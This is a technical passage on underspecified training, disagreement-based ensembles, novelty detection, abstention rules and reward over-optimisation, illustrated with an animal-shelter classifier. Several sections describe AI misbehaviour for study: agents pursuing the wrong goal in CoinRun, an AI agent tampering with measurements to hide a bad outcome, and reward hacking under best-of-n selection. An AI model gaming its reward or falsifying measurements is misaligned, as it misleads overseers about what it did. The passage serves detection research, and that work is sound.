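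Other work deals with inputs from any source. In "knows what it knows" learning (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the learner receives the right label each time it abstains. Each label eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with R rules abstains at most R − 1 times, whatever the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) assumed that the learner sees all the test inputs in advance, without labels, and that an opponent may have chosen them. Their algorithm searches for rules that fit the training data but disagree on the test inputs. It guarantees few errors on the test inputs and few abstentions on inputs from the training source.

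Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) showed that comparing two suitable models is sometimes enough to tell whether all the models that fit the data agree, even when there are infinitely many. Their task was turning questions into formal queries.

### Sampling from the networks that fit

Developers cannot list every neural network that fits a dataset, so they train a few and compare their answers. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define the set they would ideally cover as all functions whose error on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. Because this definition allows some error, a single wrong label need not exclude the intended rule.

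The easiest way to find these cases is to train the same network several times with different random seeds, because changing the seed can be enough to change the rule the network learns. The trained copies form an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs developers compare or combine. D'Amour and colleagues' copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs. Some disagreement is normal, so developers should compare the disagreement rate on new inputs with the rate on familiar ones.

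Agreement within such an ensemble is weak evidence that training settled a case. The exact method requires agreement among all the rules that fit the training data, but copies trained in the same way learn only the rules that this kind of training favours. For example, all 45 of Larson and Leach's classifiers labelled the missing-page placeholder an advertisement. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in an artificial task where the inputs were points with three coordinates. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates, so comparing the models would not have revealed that each coordinate could supply a separate rule.

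### Training two heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, looks for different rules on purpose. It trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads, which share the same features. Each head learns to label the training data correctly. The developers also supply unlabelled inputs from the place where they will use the classifier, and an extra term in the loss discourages the heads from giving related answers on them. The total loss is

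Σ (labelled loss of each head) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ D(i),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the added terms. I(i, j) is the mutual information between heads i and j, which measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's:

I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs that head i labels a and head j labels b, p(a) is the share that head i labels a, and p(b) is the share that head j labels b. The optional term D(i) penalises a head whose label frequencies differ from those the developers expect, which discourages it from, for example, labelling every animal in the unlabelled data a cat.

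In the example of the four rules for black cats and white dogs, suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs.

| Head 1's rule | Head 2's rule | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | Go by colour | 0.69 |
| Go by colour | "Dog" for white dogs only | 0.22 |
| "Cat" for black cats only | "Dog" for white dogs only | 0.08 |
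| Go by colour | Go by species | 0 |

Colour and species are the only pair among the four rules with zero mutual information, so the loss favours the two simple rules a person would want to compare. Lee and colleagues decided against the easier method of rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible, because one head could then reverse the other's label on every unlabelled input while still using the same feature.

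"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In 240 of the 4,795 training images, the bird and the background do not match. With these removed, the bird and the background each predicted every remaining label perfectly. An ordinary network then averaged 60.5% accuracy on test images but 7.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8% on the worst combination, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the better of the two networks using some labels gave 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4% when the better of its two heads was chosen in the same way.

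DivDis also worked on text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody" often appear in pairs that contradict each other. After the researchers made this link perfect in the training data, DivDis scored 71.5% on the worst group, compared with 22.8% for ordinary training and 33.3% for guessing.

The benefit was smaller on a shortcut that arose naturally. Classifiers for collapsed lungs often learn to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. DivDis raised the AUC on patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 on those with one. The researchers selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, a step that requires knowing about the shortcut in advance.

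*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses deliberate disagreement to test a whole batch of inputs. It trains classifiers to keep the known labels on familiar data but contradict the label given to each input in the new batch. If the classifiers can contradict the given labels more often on the new batch than on held-out familiar inputs, the training data constrain the new batch's labels less. When there are more than two labels, rejecting "cat" doesn't determine which other label to choose, so the loss encourages the classifier to divide its probability evenly among the others.

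### Choosing a head with one label

When one of two labels is correct and two heads disagree on an input, exactly one head is right. A person's label for that input is therefore evidence about which head learned the intended rule. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' probabilities differ, request labels for the top-ranked ones, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

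In one task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and one label was enough to select the better head. On other tasks, the researchers usually used 16 labels. With four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that trained further on 128 labelled examples.

If the cues conflict in 10% of photographs, someone labelling at random must label 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one conflict, so the choice of inputs to label matters. Labelling a few disputed photographs is also safer than labelling one, because even the better head makes ordinary mistakes. If it is right on 90% of the disputed photographs, choosing the head that agrees with a single label picks the better one 90% of the time, while choosing the head that agrees with most of three labels picks it 97% of the time.

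A single label can also settle more cases than the person who gave it intended. Suppose the staff label a white cat "cat" and the engineers keep the species head, which classifies every black dog as a dog. A rule that classifies only white dogs as dogs fits the new label equally well, but it classifies black dogs as cats. The engineers should therefore ask the staff to label a black dog too, even though one label is enough to choose between the two heads.

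People should also check whether a disputed input has a right answer. If it shows a fox, neither head can be correct. If it shows a wolfdog, the shelter's managers have to decide the label, and using that label to choose a head would extend their decision to many other animals. Until someone reviews the disputes, the classifier can abstain wherever the heads disagree.

### When features that went together come apart

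The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues arrived at a similar method from a different starting point. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and the old definition no longer worked. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of failure model splintering, and their remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new situations while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

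Model splintering and underspecification both describe rules that agree on the available data and differ elsewhere, a similarity that a reader noted in response to a post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. Model splintering also involves a change over time. For example, records from before heart surgery didn't settle whether a patient with a stopped heart was always dead, but nobody needed an answer until surgeons began stopping patients' hearts during operations.

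In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a version of the smile problem that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about. Every smiling face in the training data has "happy" written on the picture, and every unsmiling face has "sad", so the labels fit both a classifier of expressions and a classifier of words. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned this into a benchmark called HappyFaces, in which an algorithm must produce both classifiers. The algorithm receives the labelled pictures and a set of unlabelled ones, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures that conflict in this way.

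The benchmark averages the accuracy of the two classifiers. If both classifiers read the words perfectly, they would score 75%, because the words match the expression half the time on a balanced test set. Only scores above 75% therefore show progress. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own method at a mix rate of 10%.

A low mix rate is a problem for DivDis. In the cat and dog example, if only 10% of unlabelled animals are white cats or black dogs, the species and colour rules have a mutual information of 0.37. The heads can reduce this only by giving different labels to animals that both rules label the same way.

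*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes Aligned AI's method, ACE, which avoids this by training the heads to disagree on only some of the inputs. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 unlabelled photographs and assume that at least 10% are disputed. ACE picks the 50 photographs most likely to get "cat" from head 1 and "dog" from head 2, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. Training strengthens those disagreements, and the other 900 photographs have no effect on that step. ACE then picks again with the updated heads. The number of photographs it picks starts near zero and grows during training.

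ACE's performance depends on the assumed minimum share of disputed inputs. On average across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than the other methods when 10% of the unlabelled inputs were disputed. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when at least 50% were disputed and poorly when fewer were. The researchers used the true test labels to match heads to cues, so these results depend on somebody choosing the right head.

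Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models that had to recognise tampered measurements. In the trusted training data, the measurements of an AI agent's actions were always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fitted the data equally well. In the untrusted data, an agent might have altered the measurements to hide a bad outcome. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method's AUROC of 98.5%. On the other, it did better than the baselines but worse than the best method, which scored 96.1%. Unlike that method, ACE did not use the untrusted measurements in training.

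### A coin in a new place

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right end during training, the rewards fit both "get the coin" and "go to the right end". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training, and agents often went to the right end without getting it.

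Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to resolve this with ACE in *CoinRun*. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no rewards. ACE used images from these levels to produce two reward functions, one for each interpretation. The researchers trained one agent on the average of the two functions and another on the function a person chose after comparing an example image from each and picking the one that showed the intended goal. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

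| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Trained on the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

One human choice improved the result considerably, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The study covers one game, and the researchers were testing their own company's proprietary algorithm. They don't report results for an agent given the same extra training on the "go right" reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice on the new levels.

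### Building tests in which cues conflict

Moving the coin is an example of a conflicting-cue test, in which an unwanted cue suggests one answer and the intended feature another. Such a test needs only one finished model, but somebody has to suspect the cue first. Developers can build one as follows:

1. **List the cues that predict the labels.** *UNMASK* (2026), which does this for text, looks for attributes whose presence changes the probability of a label. The intended features also meet that description, so people have to decide which attributes should count.
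2. **Make the cues conflict in both directions.** The shelter needs white cats and black dogs. With white cats alone, a classifier that called every animal a cat would look perfect.
3. **Add controls.** If engineers paste animals onto new backgrounds, they should also paste some onto backgrounds that match. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a failure comes from the background or the editing.
4. **Report each combination separately.** The ordinary network's average of 60.5% on Waterbirds concealed its 7.0% on the worst combination.
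5. **Calculate what the unwanted cue would score alone.** In CoinRun, 59.1% looks like partial success until one compares it with the 55.5% for always moving right.

A cue can predict the labels without the model using it, so *UNMASK* first finds cues in the data and then separately checks whether the classifier relies on them.

A little variety in the training data may be enough to correct a model that fails the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun experiment in which the training coins were placed at random within the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that agents went to the end of the level less often as the share of randomly placed coins in training increased.

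### How the search can miss a dispute

The models being compared may all have the same preference, in which case they will not disagree. Searching for inputs on which a single model is uncertain does not solve this problem. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that a model that has learned a misleading cue also bases its uncertainty on that cue. The classifier in the worked example was 98.2% sure that the white cat was a dog, so a search for uncertain cases would have missed this case. It is also hard to tell how alike the models in an ensemble are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of shared behaviour among models are least reliable when the models are alike, because they produce few informative disagreements.

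Training for disagreement reduces this problem, but it can still miss difficult rules. Lee and colleagues built images from four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. Each picture alone predicted the training label. With four heads, DivDis scored 99.4% on the digit rule, 75.1% on the house-number rule and 66.1% on the clothing rule. Its best head for the object photographs scored 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although a reference classifier scored 68.7%. If the object photograph had been the intended cue, labelling disputed inputs could not have helped, because no head had learned that rule.

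Adding more heads does not reliably solve this problem. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), and found no meaningful improvement beyond two models or heads. The choice of network and pretraining mattered more, since the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The researchers assumed that someone always picks the best head, so their results are optimistic.

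Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads can also disagree by using irrelevant features, as long as they still label the training data correctly. For example, one of the shelter's heads might label by species, and the other might do the same except in grainy photographs, where it reverses the label. Labelling a grainy photograph would select the better head, but it would not reveal the colour rule. In the interview, Armstrong makes a similar point about images that contain the same digit twice. A person sees two cues, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of either digit also predicts the label. There are hundreds of these features, and which ones a method separates depends on which ones predict different labels in the unlabelled data.

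Finally, the unlabelled data may contain too few disputed cases, or a proportion of them that doesn't suit the method. Benoit and colleagues varied how often the cues conflicted in images that combined a digit and an object. DivDis worked best when the cues conflicted in half of the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they conflicted in all of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other proportions. Daniels and colleagues later found the same two optimal proportions.

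Developers rarely know the proportion in advance. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several assumed minimums for it and choosing the highest one that does not make the loss on held-out data much worse. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a weaker one on realistic images. However, they used the true answers to help set the threshold for "much worse", so it may not work as well on a new dataset.

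If the unlabelled data contain no inputs on which the rules conflict, disagreement training cannot separate them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a method that needs no separate unlabelled collection, but it can still compare rules only on the inputs it has. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a related limit for learning from several sources of labelled data. Even unlimited data may not identify the right features if the misleading cue behaves the same way in every source. In one of the settings studied, doubling the difference in the cue's behaviour between sources cuts the data needed to about a quarter. Engineers whose models never disagree should therefore check that their unlabelled photographs include some white cats before concluding that the training data settled how to label such cats.

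## Flagging unfamiliar inputs in use

A search for disputed cases covers only inputs collected in advance. Once the shelter's classifier is running, a fox can arrive on any night, and the system has to respond to that one photograph. Disagreement between several models can serve as a warning, but most monitoring uses a single model and a novelty score, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the input and abstains.

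### Four novelty scores

Developers can compute the standard scores from a finished classifier without retraining it. In the table, z_1 to z_K are the logits, p_1 to p_K are the softmax probabilities and h is the list of features from the second-to-last layer. Each score is signed so that a higher value means a less familiar input.

| Score | Formula | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − (largest p_i) | No label is clearly the most probable |
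| Energy | −ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)) | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value over all labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | The features are far from the average of every class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from h to the k-th closest training example | Few training examples have similar features |

Energy uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The two pairs of logits in the earlier example, (5, 0) and (−20, −25), have the same MSP score but energies of −5.0 and 20.0. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs lower all the logits. The usual training loss doesn't require that, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, but it often happens in practice. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that in well-trained classifiers, familiar inputs consistently produce larger activations than unfamiliar ones, which fits the drift that Kang and colleagues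 observed.

For the Mahalanobis distance, μ_c is the average of the features of class c in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula adds up the squared differences from the average, each divided by that feature's variance. A difference of 2 then adds 1 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5. The formula treats each class as a single cluster, with the same shape for every class. Nearest-neighbour distance does not require this, but the system has to store the features of its training examples. Developers can also apply both distances to a reward model's features.

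Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine the two distances. Apart from a constant, their score is

−√n ln(d) − m²/2,

where d is the nearest-neighbour distance, n is the number of features and m is a Mahalanobis distance. A high value here means that the input is familiar. They compute d from the final features, after dividing them by their overall length. They compute m from the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, which restores some of the information about size that the division removes.

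Researchers usually report results separately for near novelty (new classes that resemble the known ones) and far novelty. With ImageNet as the familiar data, COMBOOD had an AUROC of 0.814 on near novelty and 0.984 on far novelty, compared with 0.808 and 0.980 for nearest-neighbour distance alone. With CIFAR-100, COMBOOD did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on near novelty (0.788 against 0.802). On a test of 500 document images, it reduced errors from 79 to 39. Except in the document test, whether the novelty was near or far affected the results much more than the choice between these two scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise concludes that no single score works well for every kind of novelty.

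### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, developers score familiar examples that they kept out of training and choose a value that, say, 95% of them pass. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that also pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is confusing because "positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is a novel input that goes unflagged. Flagging a familiar input is the opposite mistake, called a false alarm.

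The false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that ranking any novelty score against held-out familiar data gives a conformal p-value, which bounds this rate. With n held-out examples, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of held-out examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and the system flags the input if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the developers will accept.

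Suppose the shelter holds back 999 photographs and sets α to 5%. The system flags a new photograph if at most 49 of the 999 score at least as high. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 50 and is flagged is at most 5%. This holds no matter how poor the classifier or the score is. The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, and for one set of 999 the actual rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

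The guarantee does not limit misses. If the novelty score were a random number, the system would still flag only 5% of familiar animals, but it would also flag only 5% of foxes. The guarantee also stops holding when familiar inputs change. If the shelter collected its 999 photographs in summer, the false-alarm rate could be much higher on dark winter evenings. Estimating the miss rate requires examples of novel inputs, and the estimate applies only to novel inputs of the same kind.

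### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that these scores don't measure what they should, which is whether an input belongs to any of the known classes. A distance between features measures whether the classifier represents the input as unusual, and a score based on logits measures the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to choose.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks learned to classify them with 95% accuracy. The features it then computed for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that distinguish them.

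*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation for a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Putting weight on a direction in the data that carries no information about the labels increases the penalty without improving predictions, so training removes that weight. An input that differs from the training data only in such directions gets practically the same features as a familiar one, so no score computed from those features can detect it.

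Sometimes the features do contain the difference, but the detector can't identify which ones matter. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in the features of four ImageNet classifiers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the novel images to find those directions. The choice also didn't transfer between sets of novel images. With one classifier, the 32 directions that helped detect one set made detection worse on two others.

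The same gap appears in text. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, removed one discussion group, about Macintosh hardware, from a text classifier's training data. Detectors given only familiar posts could barely distinguish the Macintosh posts from familiar ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.60). A linear classifier given labelled examples of both reached 0.88.

Scores based on logits can fail because a classifier can give an unfamiliar input a confident label. For example, a small network that Li and colleagues had trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. In the earlier tests on 14 ImageNet classifiers, scores based on logits had an average FPR@95 above 60%, and MSP had one of 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77.4% of novel images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model.

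A familiar input can also get an uncertain label. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with familiar photographs that each showed objects from several classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. At the shelter, a photograph of a cat and a dog together might well trigger a flag, although the classifier was trained on both animals.

### Attempts to repair the scores

In outlier exposure, developers collect examples from outside the known classes and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels when it sees them. The loss is

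(usual loss on familiar examples) + α × (loss on outliers, with an even split as the target),

where α is now the weight of the second term. Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted or differently sourced images of the known classes. A shelter that used outlier exposure might catch more foxes but mislabel more cats photographed at night.

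The benefit also depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the novel inputs that arrive later. *GEODE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 when both came from ImageNet, and 0.952 when the training outliers came from Places365, a collection of scenes. The second score is still high, so outlier exposure can work with imperfect examples, but testing it with both sets from the same collection exaggerates the benefit.

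An extra "other" class has the same limitation, as the experiment with cups and skyscrapers showed. It is most useful for animals the shelter can foresee. If foxes and hedgehogs turn up every month, the staff can train the classifier on photographs of them, but that won't prepare it for the first escaped wallaby.

Another proposal is to measure how much the classifier's answer depends on gaps in its training data, often with an ensemble of models. It uses entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for an even split between two labels. The part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between the models is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. If one model is 99% sure of "cat" and another is 99% sure of "dog", their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is 0.06, so disagreement accounts for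 the other 0.64 (the figures are rounded).

Li and colleagues object that this signal fades as familiar data accumulate. With enough labelled cats and dogs, every model will draw the same boundary between them and put a fox on the same side of it, so the models will no longer disagree about the fox even though it is just as novel. The researchers demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a mathematical approximation of the range of models that fit the data instead of an actual ensemble. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

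Real ensembles may be far from reaching the limit in this argument. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks, each on the whole ImageNet training set, yet pairs of them still disagreed on half of the ObjectNet photographs. Ensembles can therefore remain useful, but developers shouldn't assume that training on more data of a familiar kind will make an ensemble better at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

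Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to assign belief to sets of labels, such as "cat or dog", and reports better detection of unfamiliar inputs than traditional approaches. A strong belief in "cat or dog" shows staff that the network cannot distinguish between the two, but not whether the input is something else, such as a fox.

Developers can also ignore the labels and train a generative model to estimate how probable each input is among the familiar data. Li and colleagues show why even a perfect estimate may not give the best detector. Suppose the shelter rescales animals' weights so that familiar animals average 0 and novel ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar animals assigns low probability to both very light and very heavy animals, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places familiar animals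 at extremely low weights assigns lower probability to heavier animals and reaches 0.92, the best possible value. But developers would have no basis for choosing that model unless they knew that novel animals tend to be heavy.

### When detection works

Detection often works well, especially for inputs very unlike the training data, and some poor results come from faulty tests. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a benchmark of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The benchmark treated memos as novel, although the model had been trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran removed memos from both datasets and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. Anyone testing a detector should check that the supposedly novel class is absent from both the training data and the detector's reference data.

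Broad pretraining also helps, and Li and colleagues recommend it. Among 54 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones generally detected novelty better. Part of the improvement arose because some of the strongest models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied the novel test images. A model may therefore have been trained on a class that is missing from its list of labels. This helps the shelter, because a model pretrained on images of foxes is more likely to have features that distinguish them from cats. The same results may not hold for something that was absent from pretraining.

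Developers can also improve detection by learning from the inputs that arrive in use. Du's method picks out likely outliers from this unlabelled data and trains a detector on them. This partly answers the objection that developers cannot know in advance which differences will matter, though the system has to run for a while before such data exist.

Under some conditions, a detector provably works without training on any novel examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call detection learnable if an algorithm given enough familiar examples can, with high probability, bring its error as close as desired to the lowest possible. They distinguish cases where the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance from cases where it depends on the unknown data.

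| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | Not in general | No |
| A known minimum gap separates the regions | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| The regions are separate, and the density of familiar or of novel inputs varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
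| The regions are separate, and the familiar one is convex (without dents or holes) | Not in general | No |
| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Even when familiar and novel inputs lie in separate regions, a finite set of training examples leaves gaps where a new input could be either. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts an input only if it is not novel under any arrangement of the regions that fits the examples. If the regions are always more than a distance τ apart, an input within τ of a training example cannot be novel, so the procedure accepts those inputs and flags the rest. This is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 and τ as the threshold. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region.

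This result is compatible with the failure on dogs. The gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distances, and the features of dogs and cats overlapped, so no value of τ would have separated them. Pretraining can help by producing features with a gap. The developers still need to know how wide it is, and they can't learn from familiar examples alone how close a novel animal might come.

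### How many flags are right

Even a useful detector produces mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel and the detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. It catches 40 of the novel inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495 false alarms. Only 40 of its 535 flags, or 7.5%, are correct.

| Novel inputs in 10,000 | Share of novel inputs caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
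|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 40 | 99 | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 400 | 450 | 47.1% |

Catching every novel input would raise the share of correct flags to only 16.8%, because there would still be 495 false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% while still catching 40% of novel inputs would help more. This would require a better score, because raising the threshold of the same detector would also reduce the number of novel inputs it catches.

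The flags are still informative. If the staff reviewed 535 inputs at random, they would expect to find about five novel ones instead of 40. Of the 9,465 unflagged inputs, 0.6% are novel, compared with 1% of all inputs. Whether that justifies reviewing 535 photographs depends on how much harm missing a novel input causes. The reviewers also see about 12 ordinary animals for every novel one, and after a few weeks they may start approving the classifier's labels without looking.

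AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares a random novel input with a random familiar one, so it stays the same whether foxes make up 1% or 50% of arrivals. To choose a detector, a shelter needs to estimate how often novel animals arrive and how many photographs its staff can review each day.

### Deciding when to abstain

Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, gives the best threshold for abstaining if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose an error costs E and a review costs R, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the classifier's top label has probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Review is cheaper when this exceeds R, so the system should abstain if

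p < 1 − R/E.

The system should abstain below 90% confidence if an error is ten times as bad as a review, and below 50% if an error is twice as bad.

Chow's rule fails when the classifier's confidence is wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the white cat a 98.2% probability of being a dog. This implies a 1.8% chance of error, well below the threshold for review, so the system accepts the wrong label. The same happens with a fox labelled "cat" at 99.3%. Adjusting the probabilities using held-out photographs doesn't solve this if those photographs include no white cats or foxes.

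A novelty score can correct the calculation. If q is the probability that the input is novel, the top label is right with probability (1 − q)p, where p is now the probability that the label would be right for a familiar input. If a flagged photograph has a q of 7.5%, the share of flags that were right in the example above, and a p of 98%, its label is right with probability 0.925 × 0.98, or 90.7%. Accepting the label is then still slightly better than reviewing it if an error is ten times as bad as a review.

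This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If putting a fox in the cat wing is five times as bad as an ordinary mix-up, novelty alone adds 0.075 × 5, or 0.375 of an ordinary error, to the expected loss. That is nearly four times the loss assigned to a review, so the shelter should review the flag. The shelter therefore needs separate estimates of how bad it is to mislabel a familiar animal and how bad it is to mislabel a novel one.

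### Giving a coarser label

Sometimes the system can give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. Suppose the shelter's classifier also identifies breeds, which are arranged in a tree below "dog" and "cat". A dog of an unfamiliar breed arrives, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 97%. If the animal is a dog, it gives "husky" a probability of 60%, so the overall probability of "husky" is 0.97 × 0.60, or about 58%. With a threshold of 90%, the system answers "dog", which is all the staff need to choose a wing.

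Linderman, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, tested this method on 100 ImageNet classes arranged in a tree, with some classes held out as novel. The right answer for a novel image was the most specific category in the tree that included it, such as "bird" for an unknown species of bird. The classifier was right for 73% of novel images. It was right for 74% of familiar images, compared with about 83% when it always chose a specific class. Most of the held-out classes came from large branches near the top of the tree, where the right answer is a very general category, so the result is weaker evidence about novel classes that closely resemble known ones.

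Most errors on novel images were labels that were too specific, such as the name of a known species for an unknown bird. Such labels hide the novelty from the people who need to know about it. On familiar images, the classifier more often chose a label one level too general, which loses some information.

A coarser label does not help if the dispute is about the coarser category. Changing a wolfdog's label from "husky" to "dog" assumes that it counts as a dog, when that is the question the managers have to decide.

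### Turning a flag into a rule

The reviewer first finds out why the system flagged the input. If it shows a tabby in bad light, the reviewer labels it "cat", and the engineers can add it to the training data. If it shows a fox, the reviewer follows the existing written criteria and sends it to the wildlife centre. If it shows a dog–fox cross, which no rule covers, the reviewer passes it to the managers.

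Once the managers have added a rule to the written criteria, the engineers look for earlier arrivals that the rule would classify differently, correct their labels and retrain the classifier. They also have to score a new set of held-out photographs and reset the threshold, because retraining changes the features and therefore the scores. Without these steps, the system may keep flagging a kind of animal whose label the managers have already settled, or keep mislabelling it without a flag.

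If the managers saw only flagged arrivals, they would get a biased picture of what their criteria leave out, because the detector accepts some novel animals as familiar. The staff should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged arrivals. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a sample of 500 would contain about three of the 60 missed ones. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but they may include a kind of animal that the detector consistently treats as familiar.

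## Detecting reward-model errors while a policy is optimised

Selecting responses or training a policy using a reward model's scores favours whatever scores highly, including bad responses that the model overrates. Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. By contrast, nobody picks the animals that arrive at the shelter because they are likely to confuse its classifier.

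### Why a rare error matters

Suppose the shelter's assistant writes n answers to each question and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. One answer in 1,000 recommends a useless home remedy, but so reassuringly that it scores above every sound answer. The chance that none of the n answers recommends the remedy is 0.999^n, so the chance that the assistant sends one that does is 1 − 0.999^n.

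| Answers written (n) | Chance of sending a bad one | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.2 |

If the bad answers received random scores instead, the chance would stay at 0.1% for every n, so the damage comes from ranking them at the top.

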